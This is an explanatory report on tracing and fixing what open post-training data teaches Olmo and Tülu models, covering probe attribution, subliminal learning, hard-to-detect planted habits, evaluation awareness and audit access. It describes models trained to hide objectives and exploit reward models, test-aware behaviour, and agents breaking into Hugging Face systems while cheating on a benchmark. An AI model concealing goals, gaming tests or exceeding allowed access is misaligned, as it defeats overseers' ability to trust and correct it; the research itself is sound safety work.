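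The largest reduction came from removing all the data from particular models. A variant of the probe found that GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 2 27B and two versions of InternLM had supplied an unusually large share of the suspicious chosen responses. Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair with a response from any of these four models, which cut the harmful rate by 85%, to 1.17%, without lowering the GSM8K score. But the four models wrote the chosen response in nearly a quarter of all pairs, so this removed far more data than the other interventions. The other ranking methods picked different sets of four models, and removing those also cut harmful responses by more than half. A run that dropped four models at random would show how much the choice of models matters, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

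All of this requires knowing the behaviour in advance. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without specifying what to look for, by comparing the vectors for random user prompts with those for random preference pairs and clustering the results. The clusters showed that DPO had taught the model to use more bold text, write longer replies to greetings and comply with more harmful requests. In the paper, they credit this method with finding the distractor behaviour. But in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web post on the same study, they say they first noticed it in the LMSYS conversations, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have found it.

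### Predicting what a dataset will teach

In the second study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) started instead from a preference dataset and tried to predict what DPO would strengthen before running it. In their main experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's Instruct data, first with SFT and then with DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs.

They first described each response as a set of concepts, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to refusals or to web links. Their dictionary has about 65,000 features, of which about 128 are active at a time. The prediction then takes six steps.

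1. Run every chosen and rejected response through the SFT checkpoint, and record the share of its tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 clusters, each roughly corresponding to a concept.
3. Group the preference pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, without regard to which response was chosen. This gave 512 groups, typically of about 400 pairs.
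4. For each pair and each concept, count the concept's features that are active on more than 1% of the chosen response's tokens. Subtract the same count for the rejected response, and divide by the number of features in the concept.
5. Compare the average result inside each group of pairs with the average for all the other pairs.
6. Discard differences that change sign between two halves of the data, and rank the rest.

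Suppose a concept has ten features, six of them active in the chosen response and two in the rejected one. The pair's score for that concept is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. If the average score is 0.30 in a group of crime stories and 0.05 elsewhere, the difference is 0.25, and the prediction is that DPO will strengthen the concept in crime stories.

Step 3 ignores the labels because grouping pairs by what the labels favour, and then testing whether the labels favour it, would be circular. Step 5 subtracts the average elsewhere because chosen responses tend to have something in common across the whole dataset. They may simply be longer, for instance, and so contain a little more of everything. Bhalla and colleagues also compute Welch's statistic, which is large when a difference is unlikely to be chance:

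*z* = difference / √( *s*²_in / *n*_in + *s*²_out / *n*_out )

Here *s*² is the variance of the scores and *n* is the number of pairs, inside and outside the group.

A second version of the method groups prompts instead of responses, to find which concepts the data favours when a prompt is about a particular topic, such as speculative physics. Each group is often only about 0.1% of the data.

After running DPO, Bhalla and colleagues compared the model's responses with those of the SFT checkpoint. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9), while the prompt-based version reached an R² of 0.58. These are strong results, although some agreement is expected because DPO trains a model to give answers more like the chosen ones. The team also took the test prompts from Dolci, so the figures don't show how well the method predicts behaviour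 on unfamiliar prompts.

*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the study, promises predictions of what "RL" will amplify or suppress, but the experiments used only DPO. Goodfire lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among the stages it wants to cover later.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Once a developer knows that the data will teach something unwanted, removing examples is only one of the options. Bhalla and colleagues derive several others from a formula for the ideal result of preference training:

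π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β )

Here π₀ is the model before training, *r* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from π₀. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are scaled so that they add up to 1. Training shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards.

Now suppose that the reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each concept, such as helpfulness, honesty or flattery. To remove an unwanted concept *u*, the developer subtracts its part:

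*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ × *s_u*(*x*, *y*)

The score *s_u*, computed from a probe or a sparse autoencoder's features, estimates how strongly the response expresses the concept, and λ sets how much of the score to subtract.

Suppose β = 1 and two responses are equally probable before training. Both earn 1 point for helpfulness, and one earns another point for flattery. Training makes the flattering response *e*¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as the other. Setting λ = 0.5 removes half of the extra point, so the flattering response ends up about 1.6 times as probable. Setting λ = 1 removes the whole point, and the two stay equally probable. With any λ above 1, training makes the flattering response less probable than the other.

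This method, reward shaping, works without side effects only if the concepts are independent. If the flattery score also rises when a response is merely polite, subtracting it from the reward will make the model less polite.

The paper covers three alternatives. Filtering removes whole examples, or only the tokens that express the concept. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training, so that training is less likely to teach the model the concept itself. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model can associate the trait with the instruction, which is then left out after training.

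To test the fixes, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in the training data. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers and created new preference pairs for about 5% of the DPO prompts. The traits included a habit of mentioning goblins, excessive cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. The goblin data made the model mention goblins in about half of its responses. Each of the four fixes substantially reduced the planted traits in at least some cases, though token filtering worked less well for traits like formality that no particular word expresses. The researchers already knew what they had planted and built their probes from examples of it, so the experiment doesn't test whether they could discover an unknown trait.

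### What the method found in Dolci

Some groups of pairs in Dolci teach compliance with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. The chosen response accepts the fictional setting and gives what the prompt asks for, while the rejected response refuses. As expected, Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B refused fewer harmful requests after DPO, as did a 70B Llama model trained on Tülu 3's preference data. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change may be a general shift towards complying.

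The prompt-based version found narrower problems. After DPO, the Llama model flattered users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics, although its scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed. It produced more links when asked for resources on sensitive subjects, and almost all of them were invented. It also became better at naming the benchmark a question came from, which could make its test results less reliable.

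One group of preference pairs contains fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses contain the scene in detail, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. This behaviour poses little danger, but it shows why searching the data is useful, because nobody would think to test for it.

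Fixing the problems was harder than finding them. The table gives the results for four targets, with capability measured by OLMES, Ai2's evaluation suite.

| Target | Effect of the fixes | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy formatting | Token filtering and reward shaping brought it back to about the SFT level | Usually small |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Reward shaping raised refusals most consistently | Kept much of DPO's gain, with more lost for more refusals |
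| General sycophancy | Reward shaping returned it to about the SFT level but no lower | Clear losses at high strength |
| Playfulness, added on purpose | Rose steadily with the strength of reward shaping | Fell roughly in step |

Targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced others too, such as tables and emojis. The formula assumes that concepts don't overlap in this way. Steering the model towards refusal on the chosen responses backfired. The model seems to have learned to counteract the steering, which later had less effect. Steering on the rejected responses worked better. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement in refusals, so the researchers dropped it.

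According to Goodfire's announcement, the repaired dataset improves both safety and performance, with a performance gain similar to that of ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that reward shaping retains "much of" the gain.

The fixes reduced the average scores for the four narrow behaviours, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and even that was partial. The fan fiction example shows why the fixes had limited effect. Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching preference pairs, yet DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found many more similar examples in the SFT data, and suggest that other fiction in the preference pairs strengthened what the model had already learned from them. A search of only the preference data would have found real examples of the behaviour but missed most of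 its source.

### Has anyone else confirmed this?

Goodfire is building these methods into Silico, a commercial product for developing models, so it benefits from impressive results. The two studies aren't independent, since Aranguri worked on both. Ai2 (2026) published an enthusiastic article about the second study in September, but it was describing Goodfire's work and mentioned no replication by another group. Ai2 also has an interest in showing that its openness is useful. In the article, Ai2 says that preference training made Olmo more willing to write the fish stories, but Bhalla and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for their experiments on the narrow behaviours.

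Lambert and colleagues' own tests also showed Tülu 3's safety scores falling, which is independent evidence of the underlying problem. Xiao and Aranguri tried their clustering method on Olmo 3 7B as well and found that the model had become more vulnerable to harmful role-play. On the prompts in that cluster, harmful responses rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO. But they didn't retrain that model with any pairs removed. An outside check is therefore most needed for the causal claim that these methods pick out the responsible pairs better than simpler methods do.

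Such a check would take little compute for the first study, because a DPO run for OLMo 2 7B should take about 80 GPU-hours, as it did for Tülu 3 8B. A university group could repeat the main comparison several times with different random seeds, which would show whether the probe's small lead is real. The second study is harder to repeat from its description. Bhalla and colleagues say in the main text that they trained the sparse autoencoder on layer 24 with web text from FineWeb, but the appendix gives layer 20 and text from the Pile.

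Both studies needed the preference pairs and a checkpoint from before DPO, which few developers release. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no other recent, competitive model family with the necessary files. Neither study needed the pretraining data, so an open post-training recipe was enough. Much of the second study used a Llama base model whose pretraining data is secret.

### Searching the pretraining data

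When a behaviour or ability comes from pretraining, researchers need a fully open model to trace it. The simplest method is to search for matching text. Ai2's OLMoTrace (Liu et al., 2025) highlights passages in an Olmo model's response that appear word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of tokens within a few seconds and shows the documents that contain each passage. A user can check whether a surprising claim has a source, or whether an apparently original phrase is a copy.

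A match doesn't prove that the document caused the response, since the model might have written the same words without it. Text matching also works poorly for behaviours like the one in OLMo 2, where the harmful responses may share no long phrase with the pairs that taught compliance, and a standard refusal matches thousands of documents equally well.

Influence functions don't depend on shared wording. They estimate how the loss on a test answer would change if a training document *z* counted slightly more:

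influence of *z* ≈ −∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Each ∇*L* is a gradient, and *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A negative result means the document helped the model give that answer. The Hessian of a large model is far too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. Methods like LESS don't use the Hessian and compare gradients more directly.

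Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech used influence functions to investigate where Olmo 3's social reasoning comes from. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they sampled about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in the pretraining data, covering 576 categories, and calculated how much each category influenced Olmo 3's answers on four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about people, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and of science and technology.

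Answers on SocialIQA depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support text, question-and-answer threads and writing about social life. Answers on the other three benchmarks depended more on explanatory text such as technical documentation. In the kinds of text it depended on, social-science knowledge looked much more like scientific knowledge than like social reasoning.

Matlin and Chakraborty then made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. The model's SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category, so the influence estimates were at least partly right. Ai2 doesn't give the size of the difference. Unlearning is also weaker evidence than retraining without the documents, as Xiao and Aranguri did, because unlearning can damage related skills. And because the study concerns broad abilities and kinds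 of document, it doesn't show that influence functions could find the particular pages behind a specific harmful habit.

### Traits that readers can't see in the data

These methods become less useful if examples can teach a trait without seeming related to it. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this can happen. They gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then used it to finetune a copy of the model the teacher was made from. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before finetuning.

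The same thing happened when the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers. Students trained on its numbers began to give harmful answers too. The researchers had already removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and someone reading the filtered data would have found nothing else to remove.

The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, or from closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues generally saw no transfer between different base models. They also proved that if the two share the same starting weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, and will usually move it closer. The outputs don't have to concern the trait, because they reflect small changes throughout the teacher's weights. A student with different starting weights doesn't respond to those outputs in the same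 way.

This condition limits the danger for Olmo 3, whose main teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, come from other model families. The risk is greater when a developer uses one model to write training data for another model built from the same base. Even if the developer published every example, an outsider couldn't spot a hidden trait by reading them. Publishing the teacher's weights as well would help more, because an outsider could then test the teacher directly for the trait.

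Goodfire's methods might do better than a human reader, since they compare activations rather than words. Neither study tested them on this kind of data. Outsiders could run that test with Olmo by finetuning a teacher from its base model, adding the teacher's number sequences to a student's training data, and checking whether a probe for the trait ranks those sequences above ordinary ones.

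## What can researchers learn by changing one stage and training again?

A published recipe lets outsiders run a controlled experiment on a developer's own training. They take the checkpoint from just before a stage, change one ingredient, and run the stage again with the original code and settings. They then compare the result with the official checkpoint from the end of that stage. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference between the two models should come from the change. Goodfire did this when it removed preference pairs and repeated DPO to explain a behaviour it had already seen. Researchers can also use this method to plant a behaviour or find out when one appears.

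A rerun can follow the original closely. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) post-trained OLMo 2 with Ai2's own scripts, fixed to one version of the code. In the reinforcement learning stages, it kept Ai2's commands "flag for flag", apart from housekeeping options such as file paths.

Researchers can also repeat a stage without changing anything, to produce records that the developer didn't publish. Ai2, for example, hasn't released the answers that its models wrote during reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated SFT, DPO and 450 steps of reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 7B, and recorded which prompts gave the model anything to learn from. Each rerun started from a checkpoint Ai2 had released, so a problem in one couldn't affect the next.

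Researchers can also keep the recipe fixed and vary the model they put through it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that training a model on what people write about AI can shape how it behaves. To see what survives post-training, the researchers put their models through Olmo 3's SFT and DPO but left out RLVR. Because the recipe is open, critics can check whether the post-training data itself caused the behaviour.

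### A habit hidden in real preference data

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model has learned by examining its activations, often test their methods on model organisms. Most of these are made by brief finetuning. If that finetuning leaves unusually clear traces, a method could work on model organisms but fail on a model that learned its behavior in ordinary training.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by training three harmless habits into versions of two small models, Ai2's OLMo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B. One set of models states eight false facts about baking cakes as true, such as that butter should come straight from the freezer. Another favours Italian food, and the third brings up submarines whenever the subject is military.

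The team used seven training methods. Six finetune a finished model on conversations that show the habit, documents that mention it indirectly, or preference pairs that reward it. Each kind of data is used either pure or mixed half-and-half with unrelated material. The seventh, integrated DPO, needs an open recipe. The team went back to OLMo's SFT checkpoint, added the habit to Ai2's 378,301 preference pairs, and repeated the DPO stage. They changed or added less than 2.5% of the data, in a different way for each habit.

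- **Italian food:** They found pairs with prompts about food and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrite the chosen response to favour Italian dishes. The rejected response stayed as it was. This affected about 1.2% of the pairs.
- **Submarines:** They added about 7,000 pairs from other preference datasets. Gemini rewrote each chosen response to mention submarines, and the original chosen response became the rejected one.
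- **Cakes:** Gemini wrote new pairs, about 2.4% of the total, in which the two responses differ only in one false fact.

The team had first tried swapping the labels on existing pairs. They gave this up because it works only for habits already present in the data and also reverses labels meant to teach helpfulness or safety.

A habit is easier to detect when a model shows it more often, so the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all the models with a given habit showed it about equally often. The integrated OLMo models showed the cake habit in 30.6% of relevant answers (compared with 3.2% for ordinary OLMo), the Italian habit in 11.5% (compared with 3.0%) and the submarine habit in 80.5% (compared with 20.7%). Nearly all the other models came within 6 percentage points of the integrated ones. On unrelated prompts, the habits appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

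The team trained each of three habits into two base models using seven methods, which gave 42 models. Another 19 repeat some of the OLMo training with the data in a different order or with newly written submarine data, for a total of 61. The team then made 96 more by distillation, training a clean student on the answers of a teacher with a habit. The teacher and student always came from different base models, to rule out the hidden transfer that Cloud and colleagues found.

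### Which models were hardest to read

The team tried four methods on prompts unrelated to the habits. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Activation steering takes the average difference in activations between the altered model and an earlier version and adds it to the activations while the model writes, which may exaggerate the habit enough to notice. The logit lens converts activations into probabilities for the next token, and the Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how later layers would change them. For oracles and steering, a language model that didn't know the habit had to guess it from the output.

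The table shows how often the guess was right with oracles.

| How the model got its habit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO alone | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a teacher finetuned on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher finetuned on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher finetuned with DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Distilled from an integrated DPO teacher | 4.8% |

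The team estimated that wrong guesses could pass as correct up to about 6% of the time, so the oracles found almost nothing in the last two groups.

Steering gave a similar result, with the integrated models at or near the bottom for every habit and both base models. The logit lens showed the largest gap. In the OLMo model finetuned only on submarine conversations, words related to submarines received 68.7% of the probability at the last layer, compared with 3.4% in the integrated model. Italian food was an exception, where the integrated model had the highest logit-lens score of its group, but the score was only 2.4% and came from a layer where, according to the appendix, every score is at or below the noise level. The Jacobian lens gave mostly the same results as the logit lens, partly because the two are identical at the last layer.

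These results suggest that tests on the usual kind of model organism overstate how well interpretability methods work. The methods also did worse without an earlier version of the model to compare against, and outside auditors often don't have one.

It is less clear why the integrated models were harder to read. They differ from the others in starting checkpoint, learning rate and amount of data. Planting the OLMo submarine habit afterwards with pure DPO data took 368 preference pairs, while the integrated run covered about 385,000. Dilution is an obvious possible cause, because the integrated data contained 40 to 80 ordinary pairs for every altered one. The team tried only much weaker dilution in the other models, and the results from the half-and-half mixtures were inconclusive. In eight comparisons with oracles on OLMo, mixing made the habit harder to find in two and easier in two, and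 it made little difference in four.

Szablewski and colleagues call the outcome a lottery because the ranking of methods changed with the habit, the base model and even the source of the training text. Random variation doesn't seem to explain this, since changing the order of the data made little difference. But they checked that only on the cake models, whose habit was generally hard to find, which left less room for scores to vary. The Gemma results also need care, because Google hasn't published Gemma's preference data. The team instead applied OLMo's data to the finished Gemma chat model, rather than repeating Gemma's own training.

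The biggest limits are that the models are small and the habits are harmless. Findings about a 1B model that likes lasagne may not apply to a large model that hides its intentions. The team expects habits from earlier training stages to be even harder to find, but it changed only the DPO stage and so did not test this.

Distillation partly weakens the case for open recipes. It produced models at least as hard to read as integrated DPO did, with much less compute and without the original training data, so researchers who only want difficult test cases may not need to repeat a developer's DPO stage. However, the team needed the open recipe to learn how hard a realistic case is.

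### Olmo's values from stage to stage

Comparing the checkpoints a developer has released takes less compute than changing a stage and training again, because it needs no training. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, did this to see how the values of Olmo 3 7B Instruct changed during training.

They used 43,960 questions, each of which forces a choice between two values from a list of 265. The list includes "luxury" and "trauma responsiveness". Each question comes with 14 sample answers by Claude Opus 4, which range from strongly opposed (0) to strongly in favour (6) for each of the two values. A language-model judge used these samples to place Olmo's answer on both scales, and the value with the higher placing won. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value *i* a score *s_i* so that

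probability that *i* beats *j* = σ(*s_i* − *s_j*)

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. A value whose score is 1 higher than another's should win about 73% of their contests.

The ranking changed most during Instruct's SFT and DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. SFT raised cautious values, such as age-appropriateness. DPO then lowered those and raised others, such as luxury and sexual freedom. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changed the ranking little because its rewards were all verifiable. That explanation is doubtful, because *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes Instruct's reinforcement learning as the same stage as Think's, in which a language model judged the responses to about a fifth of the prompts.

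Much of the change may be in how often the model refuses. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the sample answers that most favour the value are mainly refusals, so a model that refuses more will seem to care more about all of these values. The researchers wrote a second set of questions without refusals in the sample answers. The values that had been tied to refusing still tended to rise and fall together, though less strongly, so the stages seem to have changed the model's general caution as well.

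Direct safety tests support the main pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the share of unsafe answers at twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, including these.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

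DPO raised the share of unsafe answers in both Instruct and Think. Xiao and Aranguri saw the same effect with harmful role-play. But the table also shows that every finished model is still far safer than the base model, and that the final Instruct model is less than a point worse on SORRY-Bench than it was after SFT.

A sequence of checkpoints can't show what a stage would have done from another starting point. DPO may have made Olmo less cautious because of its preference pairs, or because SFT had made the model so cautious that almost any further training would make it less so. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this problem. It compares five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. It mostly uses balanced data before the final stage, so that the model enters that stage with no strong preference.

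The MATS researchers ran DPO from Olmo's SFT checkpoint on a subset of about 16,000 pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels clearly strengthened the values linked to refusing, while the original labels produced smaller and less predictable changes. Both runs used the same responses, so the researchers concluded that it is easier to make this checkpoint more cautious than to reverse the caution it already has. If so, the starting checkpoint matters, but it doesn't explain away the effect of Ai2's preference labels.

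In another run, they trained the same checkpoint on preference data meant to teach harmlessness, in which the chosen response is the safer of the two, but the model became *less* safe. They point out that even the chosen responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written. This counts against the simplest version of delta learning, in which only the difference between the two responses matters.

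Researchers can answer some questions about causes without any training. In the output-diversity study, researchers gave Olmo 3 Think an empty thinking trace, so it had to answer immediately. This separates the effect of writing a trace from the effect of the weights. Nobody has settled why Think scores so much lower than Instruct on Do-Anything-Now, and the same method would test one possible explanation, that writing a trace lowers the score, in an afternoon.

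### When does a model begin to suspect a test?

Olmo 3.1 Think gained almost 15 points on safety after a longer run of reinforcement learning. One worrying explanation is that the longer run made the model better at recognising safety tests, and that it behaved well because it recognised them.

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, looked for the training stage at which evaluation awareness appears. They built on a finding by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that mentions of being under evaluation are nearly twice as common in Olmo 3.1 Think's traces as in Olmo 3 Think's. The two models differ only in that Olmo 3.1 Think had a longer training run, so Ai2 had in effect already done a controlled experiment on the effect of longer training.

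In the earlier study, about 3 to 6% of responses included a written suspicion of being tested, and the refusal rate for harmful requests was 3 to 18 percentage points higher in those responses. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point (6% of 18). Written suspicion therefore seems far too rare to explain a 15-point gain, unless it was much more common on Ai2's tests. These figures also leave out any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

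Bharadwaj and Kirk gave 444 harmful requests from five benchmarks to checkpoints from across the 32B model's training, with eight responses to each request. Suspicion appeared in about 1.2% of the traces at the end of pretraining. It was common during SFT, dropped sharply after DPO, and then grew about 1.5-fold during reinforcement learning.

Bharadwaj and Kirk traced the SFT result to the data. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO sets, 21% of DeepSeek R1's answers in the SFT data mention a possible test, compared with 8% of the chosen responses in the DPO data and 1.6% of the rejected ones. They suggest that suspicion dropped after DPO because the model learned from chosen responses that mostly don't mention tests. But a commenter on their post objected that DPO rewards whatever is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, which should have increased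 the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The objection fits the DPO formula, and the drop remains unexplained. They couldn't examine the reinforcement learning data because Ai2 didn't release the model's answers.

They also compared responses to the same question with and without suspicion, to check whether suspicion changes behaviour. The difference in refusals between the two seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but the results were noisy.

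All of these rates depend on what counts as suspicion. Some of the flagged passages only say that a *user* may be testing the AI's limits, which is a sensible thought about a jailbreak. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of scoring the same Olmo 3 responses. On a coarse scale, about 3 to 6% of the post-trained models' responses show awareness of a test. But more than half of the responses that score zero on that scale score 75 or higher on a scale from 0 to 100. The absolute numbers are therefore unreliable, though changes between checkpoints scored by the same judge may still be informative.

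OpenAI saw something similar in its own models. By the end of reinforcement learning for capabilities, the models reasoned about tests and oversight so elaborately in some scenarios that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether they thought they were being evaluated. Outsiders can't inspect that training run, but with Olmo they could delete the SFT traces that mention tests, repeat SFT, and check whether reinforcement learning still makes the model reason about tests.

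cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a set of checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is a first step in this direction at full size. The checkpoints come from repeating the first 100 steps of Think's SFT, with Ai2's data in its original order. The only change was to save the model every 25 steps, which lets researchers look more closely at when the suspicion first appears.

### What a rerun costs

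The table gives rough costs for repeating one stage once, at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

| Stage | 1B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on ordinary answers | 20 GPU-hours, $40 | 80 GPU-hours, $160 | 500 GPU-hours, $1,000 |
| SFT on thinking traces | – | 1,300 GPU-hours, $2,600 | 6,000 GPU-hours, $12,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on thinking traces | – | 6,700 GPU-hours, $13,400 | 140,000 GPU-hours, $280,000 |

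The reinforcement learning figures come from Ai2's own runs, and the 32B one covers all of Olmo 3.1's longer run. The DPO figures are Tülu 3's, scaled by model size and number of pairs. The SFT figures assume six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, 45 billion tokens, and GPUs that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Any of these estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. The 1B column has gaps because OLMo 2 1B isn't a reasoning model.

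One run is rarely enough, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by more than the effect being studied. Three runs with the change and three without would cost about $1,000 for DPO at 7B, and $1.7 million for the full reinforcement learning run at 32B. A university group can afford the DPO runs, and WildTrace ran its 7B DPO stage on eight GPUs. Few groups outside the large developers and government institutes could afford the 32B runs. Short runs from a late checkpoint are the realistic option at that size.

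Testing the models adds to the cost. For each model and layer in the steering test, Szablewski and colleagues generated 3,840 responses, then called a language model 80 times to guess the habit and 240 times to grade the guesses. Their project came out of LASR Labs, a London research programme, and also had a grant, but they couldn't afford to repeat the data-order check for every habit or run all four methods on all the distilled models.

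In November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share an architecture and a training recipe. Researchers can start new training runs from checkpoints saved throughout training, so they can use little compute to test whether an effect grows or shrinks with model size. These tests won't replace experiments on larger models. Szablewski and colleagues think models of about 1 billion parameters are probably too small for behaviours like deception.

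## Does an independent audit need a public release, or would private access do?

The experiments on Tülu and Olmo depended on published data and checkpoints. Developers of the most capable models publish neither, but they could give a few auditors private access to both. If those auditors can answer the same questions, there is less reason to ask developers to publish their recipes.

### What each kind of access allows

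Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the weights, activations and gradients, and can finetune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The table applies these categories to safety questions.

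| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether the model complies with the harmful requests tried | Whether other requests would work, and whether refusals come from the model or a filter |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to complying | Why it came close |
| Weights and activations | Whether an optimised attack can break the refusals | Which examples taught the behaviour |
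| Finetuning | Whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it | Where the ability came from |
| Training data and code | Whether the data rewarded the behaviour or contained test questions | Whether those examples caused it, unless the auditor can also retrain |
| Internal documents and staff | What the developer knew about a problem and did about it | Whether the records are complete |

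An auditor who can only send prompts can find failures but can't prove that the model is safe, because nobody can try every prompt. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Finetuning access is revealing because finetuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training.

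They also hope for a lot from looking inside the model. Suppose an auditor worries that a model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. Querying the model can turn up examples, but finding none proves little. If a classifier can't tell from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't doing this. This only holds if the classifier would have found the information had it been there, and later results give some reason to doubt that it would. When Szablewski and colleagues planted habits through realistic preference data, their activation oracles identified the habit only 10.8% of the time.

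Reading the training data isn't always enough for an audit. Goodfire had to rerun DPO to show that certain preference pairs had taught a model to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues don't list retraining among their audit techniques. An auditor who is allowed to read the data but not to retrain the model can find suspicious examples but may not be able to tell whether they affected the model's behavior.

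*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of queries, arguing that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, carries less risk than stronger access, and gives results faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That last claim now looks weak. Apollo Research, a safety lab that has worked with OpenAI on how models behave when they suspect a test, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that this awareness does affect behaviour. An auditor who sees only outputs has trouble telling whether a model would behave as well if it didn't suspect a test.

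### A game with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested different levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model at Anthropic to produce whatever reward models mistakenly score highly, and to conceal that goal. The training data included invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these flaws.

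Four teams tried to discover the model's goal. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded within 90 minutes. The fourth could only query the model and failed after three days.

The successful teams used several methods, including interpretability tools, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. Searching the data was unusually helpful because the invented documents described the flaws the model exploited. A goal that a model picked up by accident would probably not come with documents explaining it.

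The game is good evidence that deep access can matter a great deal, but the same three teams had both the data and the weights, so we can't tell how much each contributed to their advantage. It also involved only one model and four teams, all of whom knew there was something to find. The three teams succeeded without anyone having to publish the weights or the data, so the game supports deeper access for auditors, not public release itself.

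Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see far more, and they describe how to arrange that without making anything public. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or they could work on site. As an example of on-site work, the paper cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

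### What only an insider can examine

An auditor working inside a leading company can study the models most likely to cause serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, an incident that nobody could have investigated by retraining an open model such as Olmo.

Some risks also depend on the company as much as on the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release. Such tests also can't show whether the company monitors the model everywhere it uses it, and neither can a published dataset.

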